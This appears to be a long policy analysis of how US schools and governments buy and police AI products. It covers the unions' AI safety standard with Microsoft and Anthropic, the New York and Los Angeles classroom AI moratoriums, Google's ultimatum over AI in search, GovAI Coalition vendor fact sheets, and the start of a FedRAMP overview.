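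### What falls outside

The standard applies only to "AI Provider Educational Products". These are generative AI services designed and marketed primarily for students, educators and administrators, who log in under an agreement between the school body and the provider. The contract expressly excludes general-purpose products for search, productivity, communication and workplace assistance, even when schools license them. The Student Privacy Pledge had the same gap, but it matters more in an AI standard because so much of what pupils use is general-purpose.

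If a 12-year-old types a question about dieting into Google on a school laptop and reads the AI summary above the results, the standard would not cover that summary even if Google signed, which it has not done. The summary is generative AI, so it meets the first part of the definition. It fails the next part because Google built it for everyone who searches the web, and the contract also lists search among its exclusions. Under the standard, Google would not have to evaluate how the summary handles eating disorders, keep the child's question out of training data, or announce a change of model.

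Los Angeles disabled the summaries on school-issued devices. According to Keierleber, Google then told districts that they would lose Google search too if they refused its AI features, and 39 Democrats in Washington asked federal regulators to investigate. This reversed the threat of removal in the earlier inequality, because the vendor was threatening the buyer.

Some of Microsoft's own products are harder to classify. Schools license a writing assistant built into an office program much as banks do, so it looks like a workplace product even when pupils write essays with it. Microsoft's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools*, a fact sheet for schools and families, does not mention the exclusion. The contract also exempts two Microsoft tools that coach pupils in public speaking from Principle 2's list of banned data practices, on the ground that they process only the data needed for coaching.

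NJTODAY.NEWS's *Teachers unions sign binding AI safety and privacy agreement with Anthropic* (2026), which draws on the AFT's announcement, reports that the standard applies automatically to Anthropic's existing agreements with districts that use Claude for Teachers, its main school product. But Anthropic gives that product free to any verified US schoolteacher. The National Academy for AI Instruction's contract with Anthropic uses the same definition as Microsoft's, so a teacher who signed up alone, in a district with no agreement, appears to have no protection under it. Sparks reports that Anthropic had already warned in August that teachers who upload pupils' work without further district approval might break federal student privacy law.

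### How it binds

A company that signs the contract earns what the Academy calls "a seal of excellence" and agrees to offer the same protections to any district that asks. The company has 90 days to set up a simple process for these requests. A district can then add the terms to an existing agreement and enforce them itself.

Public accounts differ on whether districts must opt in to the protections. Gioino (2026), in *Microsoft's move in the AI school debate*, reports that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the protections would take effect for every district on 1 November whether or not it acted. But the contract binds the company only toward customers who have "opted in", and Microsoft's fact sheet describes the terms as something districts "can add". A district would be unwise to assume it is covered without checking its own paperwork.

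If a provider breaks the terms, the two sides first discuss a remedy, and the provider gets a period to fix the problem that is "reasonable under the circumstances", with no fixed number of days. While the provider is diligently working on a fix, the Academy may not revoke its participation merely because the work is unfinished. Disagreements go to senior representatives on both sides. The Academy or the AFT can revoke the seal only after these steps, and must normally give the provider five business days to comment before announcing the revocation. The provider must then stop using the seal and record the termination on its own public trust page. For urgent harm, such as illegal use of pupils' data, the Academy, the AFT or a district can go straight to court for an order.

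If a company cooperates slowly, the unions' process could take much longer than the 30-day review that ended in PowerSchool's removal from the earlier pledge. But the unions' process is stricter in that failing to supply a required document or evaluation is itself a material breach.

Losing the seal would do Microsoft little harm, since districts could still buy its products. Individual districts pose a stronger threat because they can end their agreements over an uncured material breach and seek damages. But each district can withdraw only its own contract, and one that uses Microsoft's software for email and documents would find it hard to leave, even though Principle 9 bars the company from obstructing a move. Damages depend on the district's existing agreement, so any cap in it presumably still applies. The district would also have to show a loss, and when a chatbot gives a pupil dangerous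 advice, most of the loss falls on the pupil.

The contract lasts two years unless both sides renew it in writing. A provider can leave earlier on 60 days' notice. If the Academy revokes the seal, a district that has already written the terms into its own agreement keeps them, so districts have a good reason to add them early.

Few districts had added the terms by December. Justin Spelhaug, who oversees Microsoft's work with schools, told Keierleber that about two dozen had expressed interest. The country has roughly 13,000 districts. The option had been open for only a month, and district lawyers are slow, so the number may grow quickly. But interested districts may not go on to add the terms, and a standard that protects only the districts that ask for it will tend to miss those with the fewest staff to make the request.

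### Objections and replies

Kelly Clancy, a New York parent who campaigned for a moratorium on AI in the city's classrooms, called the standard "a giant nothingburger" because it did not address AI's effects on learning and well-being. Spelhaug replied that AI tools can hinder pupils when schools use them casually, without a teacher's oversight, but are valuable when they help pupils explore a subject in more depth. That reply is about good teaching, and no principle in the standard requires evidence that a product helps anyone learn.

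Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, gave a more mixed verdict. In its *Statement on AFT/UFT Deal with Microsoft* (2026), it welcomed the limits on data collection and the ban on using the data for training and advertising, but hoped the agreement would not fool schools into thinking AI products were safe for children. Common Dreams' *As Congress Fails to Take Action on AI* quotes Fairplay's director, Josh Golin, who wants a five-year pause on generative AI in schools. Golin argues that the agreement leaves enforcement to schools, "which they are not in a position to do", and that attorneys general and private lawsuits should enforce industry-wide rules.

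The unions largely agree. Weingarten wants the safeguards in law and says the contract responds to the government's failure to act. Microsoft also calls it a stopgap. Both union leaders backed New York's moratorium after signing. Michael Mulgrew, the UFT's president, argues that the power to end agreements and seek damages at least starts to level the playing field.

Golin's point about enforcement is still strong, because districts don't get the engineers they would need to discover that a vendor has trained a model on their pupils' essays. The Academy can ask a senior officer of the vendor to state each year that this has not happened, but that is still self-certification, even if a named person signs it. The seal may also give regulators a way to act, since a company that advertises it while breaking the terms could face the same kind of deception claims that Texas has brought against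 PowerSchool.

Privacy specialists have narrower worries. The contract lets providers improve their products using "telemetry", technical data about how a product runs that no longer identifies anyone. Sparks points to research showing that AI models can often re-identify people from anonymised records. For example, a pupil's essay about a family fight on holiday in Maine, combined with a teacher's request for a letter about the same family's divorce, might identify the child. The telemetry exception doesn't cover those records, because the contract treats essays and prompts as school data and bars their use in training even after de-identification. Still, the provider decides which records count as telemetry, and a district would struggle to check those decisions.

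Amelia Vance, a student privacy lawyer, told Keierleber that the standard was far from the first industry-led effort. Commenting in Education Week (2025) on an earlier company pledge about AI education, Vance had asked for fewer pledges and for federal checks on whether companies' safety claims were true. The contract improves on a pledge because it names remedies, but it includes no such checks.

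The companies' money has drawn the sharpest political criticism. The World Socialist Web Site's *AFT President Weingarten's AI "safety standard" is a corporatist pact with Microsoft* (2026) objects that the union signed the standard with a company that funds the union's academy. Cherkin and Champney's *An Uncomfortable Union* had already attacked the partnership, arguing that nobody can use AI ethically because companies build the models on plagiarised work. Fortune's *Why OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic are funding millions in teacher training* (2025) describes Microsoft's grant to the AFT as part of a $4 billion programme that also gives schools the company's AI tools.

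Before the standard existed, The Independent reported the unions' defence that educators design and lead the training, cover tools from several companies, and own the materials. This addresses the worry about biased lessons, but not the Academy's newer job of deciding whether a funder has broken the rules. The partnership is worth an average of $4.6 million a year, and revoking Microsoft's seal could put part of that at risk. TRUSTe's fees gave it a similar conflict of interest.

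So far the unions don't appear to have been captured by their funders. In May 2026 Weingarten called for a ban on pupils' use of AI in elementary schools, which goes against all three funders' interests, and the AFT kept negotiating with Anthropic for two months after Microsoft had signed. A better test will come when a signatory breaks a term and the Academy has to decide what counts as a "reasonable" time to fix the breach.

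## New York and Los Angeles restrict school AI, 2026

On 2 September 2026, a week before the unions announced their standard with Microsoft, the two largest US school districts, New York City and Los Angeles, restricted pupils' use of generative AI, which produces text or images in response to a prompt. New York required 38 products to have their AI features removed or be withdrawn from classrooms, and some vendors changed their products within weeks. Google has refused to offer schools a search engine without AI.

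### How New York approves school software

New York City schools can make small software purchases directly from any vendor, but expensive products usually have to come from a company that the Education Department has already signed to a citywide contract, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC’s new school AI ban explained* (2026). Those contracts therefore work as an approved list for expensive products. A panel votes on the contracts. Around the end of 2025 it rejected four for AI products, according to NYC Public School Parents (2026), a campaigners' blog that welcomed the result.

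AI tools that handle pupils' data need a further check. News 12 New York describes a ten-step review called ERMA (Enterprise Request Management Application) and a portal where staff can look up whether a tool has passed. Approval comes with conditions, including age restrictions, human oversight and reviews of what the AI produces. Under these conditions, the school has to catch bad answers after it starts using the product.

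In March 2026 New York City's education department published AI guidance that allows some uses, prohibits others and advises caution with the rest. Gothamist's *NYC schools get AI guidance using red light, green light model* compares it to a traffic light. More than 1,400 parents had called for a ban. Tech Policy Press' *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* reports that after a backlash the schools chancellor, Kamar Samuels, admitted that the draft guidance "missed the mark". In July he asked principals to stop buying software until new guidance was ready, according to Chalkbeat's *Kamar Samuels asks NYC schools to pause software purchases* (2026).

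The freeze lasted nearly two months. When buying resumed, the department's IT, legal and contracts teams began reviewing every new request for education technology under $25,000. Small purchases usually escape scrutiny, so this closes a gap, but a deputy chancellor warned principals that the reviews would "take some time". The department still had little hard data on how much AI its 1,600 schools were using, and it declined to release the results of a survey that asked them.

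### The one-year pause

New York City's policy bans student-facing generative AI, such as chatbots and tutors that respond to prompts, from preschool through eighth grade. The ban lasts for at least the 2026–27 school year and covers nearly 600,000 children, about two-thirds of those in the school system. Hidalgo (2026), in *NYC's DOE AI Ban?*, an analysis by the civic technology group BetaNYC, points out that the broadest part of the policy got the least attention. In every grade, the policy bans companion chatbots with no exemption, and the education department also blocks ChatGPT, Claude and similar services.

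High schools can use generative AI in career and technical courses and in five pilot programmes, which the department limits to 50,000 pupils, or about 17% of those in high school. *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* gives the weekly time for each. Quill gets 15 minutes, for instance, and Edia gets 20 minutes, in class and never for homework. These times do not restrict what the AI may tell pupils.

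Teachers may still use AI to plan lessons, translate and draft messages, but not to grade work or help with pupils' mental health. The city also exempts some required assessments, as well as technology for pupils with disabilities and for English learners with specific needs.

*Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026) also announces an "exhaustive review" of all technology in the schools, which will bar any tool whose function is not "mission-critical to learning". Reviewers will consider the vendor's accountability for safety and transparency, evidence that the product helps pupils learn, and user feedback. This goes well beyond the privacy questions in a normal school review. But the announcement sets no pass mark, and a reviewer could apply these criteria by reading the vendor's documents without trying the product.

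Enforcement is also limited. Mayor Zohran Mamdani said he trusted teachers, principals and superintendents to carry out the policy. Mulgrew, of the UFT, worried that schools would have to work out "after the fact" whether the products they used were allowed.

### The 38 products

Mamdani announced that the city would discontinue more than 38 programs it had previously allowed, or disable their AI components. He did not name them, and parents had no public list for seven weeks. Chalkbeat's *NYC barred 38 AI tools in schools* (2026) published the list on 23 October, after reporters had requested it for more than a month. The list included widely used reading and maths curriculums and tools for assessing pupils.

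Officials said the products came from existing citywide contracts, so most had presumably passed an earlier review. It is less clear how the department picked these 38. The mayor said they did not meet new "safety and oversight standards", while the department said the restrictions applied to student-facing generative AI features. The mayor's description implies that somebody assessed each product's safety, but the department's would require only identifying which products had those features.

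The vendors' complaints fit the second description better. Chalkbeat contacted all 38 companies, and several said they did not use the kind of AI the policy prohibits and did not know why the department had flagged them. 商傳媒's *紐約市禁逾38款學生用AI工具 部分廠商質疑產品誤上黑榜* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of the foreign coverage, names two of them. Houghton Mifflin Harcourt, a large textbook publisher, had several products on the list, including the reading program Read180, and said none had AI features for pupils to use. Wordly, which makes a translation tool for English learners, said it used no generative AI and pointed to the policy's exemption for tools like its own.

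Either the department made mistakes or the companies described their products too favourably, and only a test could show which. Leonie Haimson, a privacy campaigner, said that nobody should take companies' word about their AI features, and called for a more open process in which the department evaluates products independently. Haimson (2026) had also criticised the city's approvals, including the AI pilots, a week earlier in *Problematic ed tech products now approved for use for NYC schools*.

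Some of the confusion comes from the technology. In *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026), Stanford education professor Victor Lee said that generative AI is hard to separate from older kinds of AI. Predictive text in email, for example, used to run on simpler software and now sometimes runs on a generative model. Lee expected "weird, unexpected edge cases", and a translation tool for English learners is a good example.

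The 38 included one of the department's own tools, a chatbot teaching assistant that it had developed with Microsoft and put into six schools the year before.

### What the vendors changed

A handful of companies told Chalkbeat that they had switched off their AI features and had permission to continue. 商傳媒 reports that one of them, All In Learning, which makes assessment tools, disabled its AI grading right after the mayor's announcement and stayed in more than 100 New York schools. Another, Magma Math, a maths platform that gave pupils AI-generated hints, turned off its AI and got clearance on 5 October, less than five weeks after the announcement. It also produced paper versions of its maths problems.

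So the list did change products, and much faster than the Student Privacy Pledge did. The inequality from the first section explains why. For Magma, c was small because the hints were one feature in a platform that works without them. V covered every New York school that used the platform. p was high because the department had already named the product, so Magma could not expect to go unnoticed.

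The company behind Amira, an AI reading tutor, said that 222 schools used it. In September the mayor's education adviser, Ailish Brady, said that the company would turn off the tutor's AI components, but the department later decided that the product could not work without them and barred it completely.

All of these changes removed AI without making it safer. They treated a maths tutor that gave accurate, kind hints the same as one that gave wrong or harsh hints, so a vendor that had spent money on good behaviour gained nothing by it. During the pause, only AI vendors that are in the high-school pilots or hope to return afterwards have a reason to show New York that their models behave well. The prospect of returning could matter to vendors, since the department's budget is about $40 billion. Meg Leta Jones, a Georgetown professor who studies technology and families, told Klein that she hoped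 the moratoriums would lead to ideas about how to build safe products for schools, adding that "we're just not even close".

The changes may also be limited to New York and easy to reverse. A company can usually switch a feature off for one customer, so pupils in other cities probably still get Magma's hints. A later update could switch a feature back on in New York. Chalkbeat found it unclear how officials would decide that a company had removed enough AI. If they rely on the company's statement, the company is in effect certifying itself.

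The policy also has drawbacks for pupils. Richard Buery, a former deputy mayor who runs the Robin Hood Foundation, an anti-poverty charity, objected to a blanket ban because teachers were using these tools to give pupils faster feedback. Janice Jackson, a former head of Chicago's schools, warned in Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026) against throwing out technology that helps pupils with special needs and those learning English. New York's exemptions partly address these concerns, although Wordly's experience suggests that an exemption does not help much if reviewers miss it.

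However, the evidence that the barred features helped pupils is weak. Apfel writes in *Study* that the non-profit EdReports found only one of ten vendors had third-party evidence that the AI features in its teaching materials improved results.

### Los Angeles

Later on 2 September, Los Angeles announced a one-year moratorium on generative AI for all of its estimated 378,000 students, which surprised some district officials, according to Tech Policy Press. The policy is broader than New York's because it includes high schools, but Stanford SCALE's *Schools Ban AI For Students While Teachers Get It Free* notes that it applies to devices the district issues. Students can therefore still use chatbots on their phones at home.

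A rule about devices avoids some of New York's arguments over which products count, since the district controls the settings on its own laptops. It is harder to apply to products that pupils need for other reasons, most importantly Google search. Google now shows AI summaries above search results by default and offers a conversational "AI Mode". Common Sense Media, a non-profit that rates technology for families, judged both "unacceptable" for children, citing inaccurate answers and a failure to respond to signs of unsafe behaviour.

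Los Angeles first told students not to interact with the AI summaries. This was unlikely to work well because the summaries appear at the top of the page, and children have read them before deciding to ignore them. The district later blocked the AI features.

### Google's offer to schools

At the start of November Google said that from January it would block search for K-12 students unless their district turned it on, and that districts that did so would get AI with it. LA School Report's *New AI ‘Ultimatum’ Sparks Concern Over Google’s Power in California Schools* quotes Chris Phillips, Google's head of education, on schools that want AI off: "they have the choice to not have Search on at all". A day later Google clarified that districts could keep search while turning off its Gemini chatbot and Gemini Notebook, but that the AI summaries and AI Mode would stay.

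Google described the plan as a response to schools. Teachers had complained that pupils used AI to skip the work, and schools had asked for more control. The new school version of search would therefore default to "Guided Learning", which takes pupils through a problem step by step instead of giving a quick answer. Google's account is at least partly plausible, since districts that took no action got AI summaries in September but will get no AI from Google search from January. Guided Learning also changes how the AI behaves towards pupils, which the vendors on New York's list did not have to do. If the complaints of the previous months prompted this change, schools have had some influence over the behaviour of one of the world's most widely used AI products.

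Google also has the practical argument that removing AI summaries at school reduces only part of children's exposure to them. About three-quarters of American teens and tweens already use or interact with AI summaries in search results, according to a Common Sense Media report.

The districts argue that they should decide what children see in class, especially while AI's effects on learning are largely untested. In the transcript *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026), Mamdani spoke of "refusing to surrender our classrooms to profit motives". Lila Byock, who founded the Los Angeles parents' group Schools Beyond Screens, called Google's plan "bullying". She objects to the bundling, which means a school that wants pupils to look up the boiling point of nitrogen must also accept an AI model, however good Guided Learning turns out to be.

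It's unclear whether Los Angeles blocked the AI features before or after Google's announcement, because the district never formally announced the block. Keierleber puts the block first, which would make Google's plan partly a response to it. PBS News' *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access, Los Angeles blocks AI* (2026), an Associated Press report of 27 November, presents the block as happening while Google's threat was in place, and quotes a parent leader who said it caught families by surprise. The block suggests that a search page without AI is technically possible, and that Google's refusal to supply one is a product decision.

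Google's January deadline was still in place at the end of November, and by early December the 39 Democrats had asked federal regulators to investigate. NPR's *Why is Google cutting off search from AI-free schools?* (2026) found parents and educators frustrated and still guessing at the company's motives.

### Why Google can refuse what Magma accepted

Google and Magma Math faced much the same demand, to let pupils use their products with the AI switched off, but the two companies would put different numbers into p × V > c.

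A hypothetical small vendor earns $300,000 a year from New York schools, and switching off its hints would take $10,000 of engineers' time. The department has already named the product, so p, the chance of losing that revenue by refusing, is perhaps 90%. The expected loss from refusing is $270,000, far more than $10,000, so the company quickly complies.

For Google, V is small. Schools don't pay for search, so Google's main losses from a ban are young users' search habits and some goodwill with districts that also buy its other products. The New York and Los Angeles policies together cover just under a million pupils, about 2% of the US public school total. But c may be large even though the engineering is cheap. If Google supplied an AI-free search engine to Los Angeles, other districts would ask for one, and then perhaps libraries, parents and employers. Google has put AI at the centre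 of its search product and has reason to avoid that precedent. Suppose it valued the schools' custom at $20 million and avoiding the precedent at $50 million. It would then refuse even if p were 1, because removal can't cost it more than V.

A dominant vendor can also influence how likely districts are to hold firm. Google announced its terms openly, so the only uncertainty is whether districts will go without its search engine. Pupils use it for research and assignments, and teachers have planned lessons around it. By offering only AI search or no Google search at all, the company made it harder for districts to hold firm, and so less likely that many will. Magma could not have done this, because New York schools would have bought another maths platform if it had threatened to leave.

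Apple was also large when it left the EPEAT registry, but buyers could switch to other registered computers, and Apple had a reputation with shoppers to protect. Google risks less with its ordinary users, most of whom already see the summaries every day.

### What districts can do

A district that wants to keep Google search can opt in, turn off Gemini, and accept Guided Learning. That may be enough for a district worried mainly about cheating. A district worried about wrong answers or missed signs of distress should test the new version first, because the fault that led to Common Sense Media's rating could remain after the change to a tutoring style.

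Another option is to opt in and filter out the AI features, as Los Angeles has done. This works only if Google keeps building its pages so that filters can recognise those features. Google also may not allow it after January, when opting in will mean accepting search with AI.

Districts could instead leave Google search off and use a rival such as DuckDuckGo, which lets users turn off its AI answers. Schools could keep their Chromebooks and Google documents, because the January plan concerns search. Staff would need retraining, results might be worse on some queries, and pupils would still see AI-written text on the websites they visit. If enough districts did this successfully, Google's threat would be much weaker, so a well-run trial in one large district would be valuable to the others.

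Districts could also bargain together. If many large districts demanded the same terms, V would rise, but on the invented figures above, what Google stands to lose would have to more than double for this to work. A federal investigation or a state law would give Google a reason to agree that doesn't depend on how much any school buys.

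## Vendor fact sheets for US cities and counties

Cities and counties have already tried the joint bargaining that school districts might use with Google. In 2023, staff in San José, California, asked companies how their products handled privacy and data, but the companies were reluctant to answer, and other governments had the same trouble. About 50 agencies met in the first week of November 2023 to join forces, according to *Government AI Coalition*, the GovAI Coalition's account of its founding. In March 2024 the coalition released its first documents, including standard contract clauses and a form for vendors called the AI FactSheet. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), in an analysis co-written by a San José employee, singled out these two as critical to reforming how governments buy AI.

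The GovAI Coalition's *Join the Coalition* now lists more than 600 public bodies as members, from New York City to a cemetery district in California. In April 2026, Government Technology's *San Jose City Council Makes GovAI Coalition a Nonprofit* put the total at more than 900 agencies.

### The sheet and the register

A vendor fills in the GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems* while a government is deciding whether to buy its product. The template has 23 open questions, which the vendor answers in its own words. Some cover topics such as the product's purpose and the security standards it meets, and many others concern model behaviour. The vendor has to describe the product's biases, the conditions in which it performs poorly, and the errors it can make, including hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). It also has to list the product's performance metrics,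 with the current level on each, and disclose whether anyone has studied the product's accuracy or bias.

No answer on the fact sheet disqualifies a product. The form would still be complete if a vendor wrote that its chatbot is wrong a third of the time.

The coalition keeps completed sheets in a searchable public register where officials can browse AI products. The GovAI Coalition (2025) counted more than 50 sheets in August 2025, when the register was still a trial version. On the coalition's early sign-up form, *General Vendor Information*, vendors pledged to "complete and maintain" a sheet for every AI system they meant to sell to governments, but the form named no penalty for breaking the pledge.

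As with the Student Privacy Pledge, buyers can choose a vendor that never signed up. In the GovAI Coalition's early planning slides, formal adoption by each agency was optional. On its website, the coalition still only "encourages" companies to submit sheets, but filing one has become a first step for vendors that want to join the coalition or sell to its members. So V, the sales that depend on being listed, varies with how many members insist on a sheet.

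The coalition mainly checks that a sheet is complete before adding it to the register. It does little to check whether the answers are accurate or technically sound, and leaves each government to interpret them.

### What vendors wrote

Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, examined whether the completed sheets give governments what they need. They interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public bodies, for 60 to 90 minutes each. They also collected the 39 sheets that vendors had submitted by October 2025, including some that were not public. Two researchers independently scored the answers from 1 (little or no relevant information) to 3 (specific detail), using a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US digital rights non-profit, and settled their disagreements.

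Vendors did best on intended use, where 16 of the 39 earned the top score. For example, they explained clearly that a tool helped staff process permits or detected urban blight. On training data, 22 earned the lowest score and 10 earned the middle one. One vendor of software that recognises objects in city streets wrote that its data were "collected with proprietary methods", and that these methods exceeded best practice. Another earned a 2 by explaining that it had trained its chatbot for residents on web pages its government customers had already published.

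Twenty-one of the 39 gave no performance results. Most of these mentioned a metric but gave no figure for it. A typical answer, for a chatbot used by office staff, was that it "demonstrates high accuracy based on internal validation tests and from current customer feedback". Other vendors answered a different question. One reported a 70 to 90% cut in report-writing time, which doesn't show whether the reports are correct.

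No vendor earned a 3 on performance. The better answers gave a figure without a method, such as a second office chatbot's precision of 79.5% against a target of 90%. The figure helps the buyer see that about one answer in five falls short, but the buyer can't tell what the test questions were. An error rate that would be a nuisance for questions about library opening hours could lead to people losing their homes if the questions were about eviction deadlines. None of the vendors reported a test on a public dataset, so officials can't compare products either.

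The scores measure what vendors wrote, so a product with a poor sheet may still be good. The rubric wasn't designed for a form with many questions, so the researchers had to decide which answers counted towards which score. All the vendors had chosen to take part in a transparency scheme, and vendors who didn't join may well disclose less.

### Why vendors disclose so little

Vendors told the researchers that they worried about competitors and the law. Anyone can request many government records, and one vendor warned that its answers "could get right into your competitor's hands". Another would not describe its methods because "that's our edge". Small firms without lawyers were especially cautious. Many vendors also build their products on another company's model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, and have never seen its training data.

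These reasons explain the missing information about training data much better than the missing test results. A vendor that rents its model can't describe how the model's maker trained it, but it can ask its own chatbot 500 typical questions from residents and count the wrong answers. Publishing that count would not reveal the vendor's code or its instructions to the model.

A precise accuracy figure would, however, reveal how often the product fails. The vendor that wrote 79.5% competes with vendors that wrote "high accuracy", and a hurried official may prefer the vaguer claim. That claim is also legally safer because it is hard to disprove. Some vendors may have no results to report because they never ran a proper test.

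Publishing the sheets adds to the problem, because vendors see the register as advertising. One vendor wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its sheet, and another promised to "revolutionize government operations". A confidential sheet might be franker, but governments would lose the benefit of sharing it, and public records laws might make it public anyway.

### What officials do with the sheets

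Some officials didn't want technical detail. A finance specialist in a small city told the researchers that they didn't care about the programming and wanted to know how the product would solve the problem. Others wanted much more detail, especially about training data and whether a product would keep learning from the city's records. Both officials and vendors acknowledged that agencies may lack the skill to interpret a detailed answer.

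Officials therefore often rely on outside certificates such as SOC 2, an auditor's report on how a company protects data. As Kuehnert and colleagues point out, no comparable certificate covers how a model behaves or whether it suits a particular job, so buyers depend on what the vendor chose to write about those questions.

The researchers still think the sheets are worth having because they can start a conversation between agencies and vendors. One privacy specialist described a vendor that "felt safe in the relationship", gave an imperfect answer and then worked with the agency to improve it. If a vendor writes only that it manages bias through mandatory human review, an official can ask who does the reviewing and how often they overrule the software. In TechBetter's *New research*, Ravit Dotan, one of the researchers, advises agencies not to expect everything at the start, and to judge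 a sheet by whether it gives them enough to begin that discussion.

This is good advice for a city with an AI specialist and time for meetings. But it loses much of the benefit a shared register could offer, because what a vendor tells San José in private helps Ketchikan, Alaska, only if San José passes it on. The researchers suggest that governments share their experiences as customers, which would help, and combine the sheets with independent audits, trial runs and their own tests.

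### Badges and tiers

One idea under discussion has been a "GovAI Stamp of Approval". The researchers asked interviewees about a version in which better fact sheets would earn higher badges, which would bring better rewards, such as a preferred place in the register or faster contracts. They also asked officials how to adjust scrutiny to a product's risk, so that a pothole detector would face less scrutiny than software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend.

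A badge would give vendors a reason to write more. But if the coalition graded only the fact sheets, a company could earn a high-level badge by hiring a good writer. The researchers recommend against basing any quality certification on the sheets alone.

Tying the badge to a common test would avoid this. The coalition already has some of the material for testing translation tools, since its members have pooled nearly 27,000 translations in 15 languages. It could run a new, unpublished set through each vendor's product and publish the scores. A few vendors in the study mentioned BLEU, a standard measure of how closely a machine's translation matches a human one, or a similar metric for speech recognition, but gave no results. Trade secrecy would be a weak excuse for refusing the test, because testers need only the product's output.

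Other products would be harder to test. A tool that summarises council meetings has no single correct output, so somebody would have to write the test and pay people to grade the summaries.

### Checklists in other countries

Governments elsewhere have had similar trouble with checklists that officials complete before buying AI. Zick, Kortz and colleagues (*AI Procurement Checklists*, 2024) studied Canada's rules on automated decisions and a template from the World Economic Forum, and spoke to officials in Canada, Brazil and Singapore. They also had a Harvard research group look for ways a vendor could follow the template's wording while defeating its purpose. Most of the loopholes relied on reading a requirement narrowly. For example, a vendor could avoid a transparency requirement by claiming that its algorithm was too complex to explain. Simpler models are often just as accurate, but a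 buyer without expertise wouldn't know to ask for one.

Equal accuracy across groups can also mislead a buyer. Suppose that software for predicting reoffending is wrong about 20 of every 100 white defendants and 20 of every 100 black defendants. The vendor can truthfully report 80% accuracy for both groups. But if the software rates the 20 black defendants as too dangerous and the 20 white defendants as too safe, it discriminates against black defendants. To detect this, a buyer would have to ask for the rate of each type of error in each group.

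Zick and colleagues compare these checklists to pilots' checklists, which remind a trained pilot what to check but do not enable a passenger to fly the plane. They also found that some purchases never went through the checklists. One city's study used AI to analyse camera footage of parked cars in a heavily policed neighbourhood, but it covered a single square, so its price fell below the threshold for review. In another case, officials bought a system for managing welfare claims without thinking of it as AI, although AI decided the order in which caseworkers saw the claims.

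Some governments had expert units that could give buyers hands-on help partly because agencies bought only a few AI systems a year. US states and cities buy far more, which strengthens the case for sharing a few experts through a body like the coalition.

### Making disclosure compulsory

The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) calls for states to require fact sheets before they award or renew a contract. Its analysis of AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah found that 77% of the provisions were boilerplate, 5.3% dealt with transparency, and 2.4% dealt with fairness and accountability.

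Making the sheets compulsory would raise V from a place in a register to the whole contract. Vendors would probably submit many more sheets, but not better ones, because they could still meet the requirement by writing "high accuracy". The chance of losing a sale over a bad answer, p, would stay close to zero until somebody had the authority and the skill to reject it. An easy first step would be to require a number, a test set and a date for every performance claim, since a clerk could enforce that rule.

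California already has a signed form for generative AI, the California Department of General Services' *GenAI Reporting and Factsheet* (2024). The vendor agrees to file an updated form if it later identifies new or unreported uses of generative AI in the contract, which is a firmer duty than the coalition's pledge to "maintain" a sheet. Other bodies have written their own forms, including the State Bar of California's *Vendor AI FactSheet* (2026), and each new form makes vendors' answers harder to compare.

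A newer form from GovRAMP (2026), a non-profit that verifies the security of cloud products for state and local governments, has 37 short items, many of them yes-or-no questions. For instance, vendors must state whether administrators can delay a model update and whether they can return to an earlier version afterward. An official can verify a "yes" in the product's settings, but no item requires accuracy figures. GovRAMP describes the form as a first step in a government's own checks, not a full procurement or compliance tool.

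The coalition's sheet also has an open-ended question about updates, including whether customers may stay on the current model. Sacramento County's *AI FactSheet* reproduces a sample answer, taken from an IBM example, in which customers who refuse the annual update lose the product. That answer is clear and would be more useful to a buyer than most in the study, but it doesn't let customers keep the current model.

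StateTech's *State and Local Security Leaders Share How They Handle Vendor AI Use* (2026) reports that GovRAMP now notifies participating agencies when a vendor adds generative AI to a product. This is better than waiting for vendors to revise their forms, although adding AI for the first time is easier to define than a change to existing AI.

### Since the study

The GovAI Coalition doesn't appear to have changed its *FactSheet for AI Systems* much since the study. A June 2026 copy opens with the same questions, and there is no public sign that the coalition has begun checking answers for accuracy.

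The coalition may soon be able to review vendors' fact sheets. On 7 April 2026 San José's council voted unanimously to turn it into an independent non-profit, which officials expected to take about nine months. Until then volunteers had done much of the work, and a board member told San José Spotlight that the change would allow for dedicated staff. The review is small enough to be practical, since one person who spent a day on each of 50 sheets, and sent back every performance claim that came without a number and a method, would finish in about ten weeks.

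Macasero reports in *San Jose reshapes AI coalition into nonprofit, eyes global role* that the coalition plans to raise revenue from events, training and private-sector sponsorships. If AI vendors become sponsors, the coalition will have the same conflict of interest as TRUSTe, and it should decide how to handle that before it awards anyone a stamp of approval.

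## FedRAMP: security authorization for government cloud and AI services

The federal government's Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) is stricter than the coalition's fact sheets, whose answers hardly anyone checks for accuracy. It covers cloud services, the software and computing power that vendors run in their own data centres and supply over the internet. An outside firm tests a service's security before the service joins a public list. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) created the programme in 2011, and Congress wrote it into law in December 2022. The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's purchasing agency, runs it. Agencies used to vet the same service separately, and FedRAMP's founders wanted one review to serve them all.

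### How a service gets onto the list

The process starts by assessing how much harm a security failure could do. *Cloud Security* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes three impact levels. At the low level, a leak, an unauthorized change or an outage would have limited effects on an agency or the public. At the moderate level the effects would be serious, and at the high level, which covers many police, emergency and health systems, they could be severe or catastrophic. In April 2023 about three-quarters of agencies' authorizations were for moderate-impact services.

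The impact level determines which security controls the vendor needs. A control is a specific safeguard, such as limiting who can log in, recording what users do, or encrypting data as they travel between servers. Higher levels require more of them. On the traditional route, the vendor then goes through these steps:

1. It finds a federal agency willing to sponsor it, and writes a plan describing its controls.
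2. It hires an accredited outside assessor, which tests the controls and reports the results.
3. It draws up a schedule for fixing the weaknesses the assessor found.
4. The sponsoring agency reviews the documents and, if it accepts the remaining risk, authorizes the service for its own use.
5. FedRAMP's staff review the package and mark the service as authorized on a public website, the FedRAMP Marketplace.

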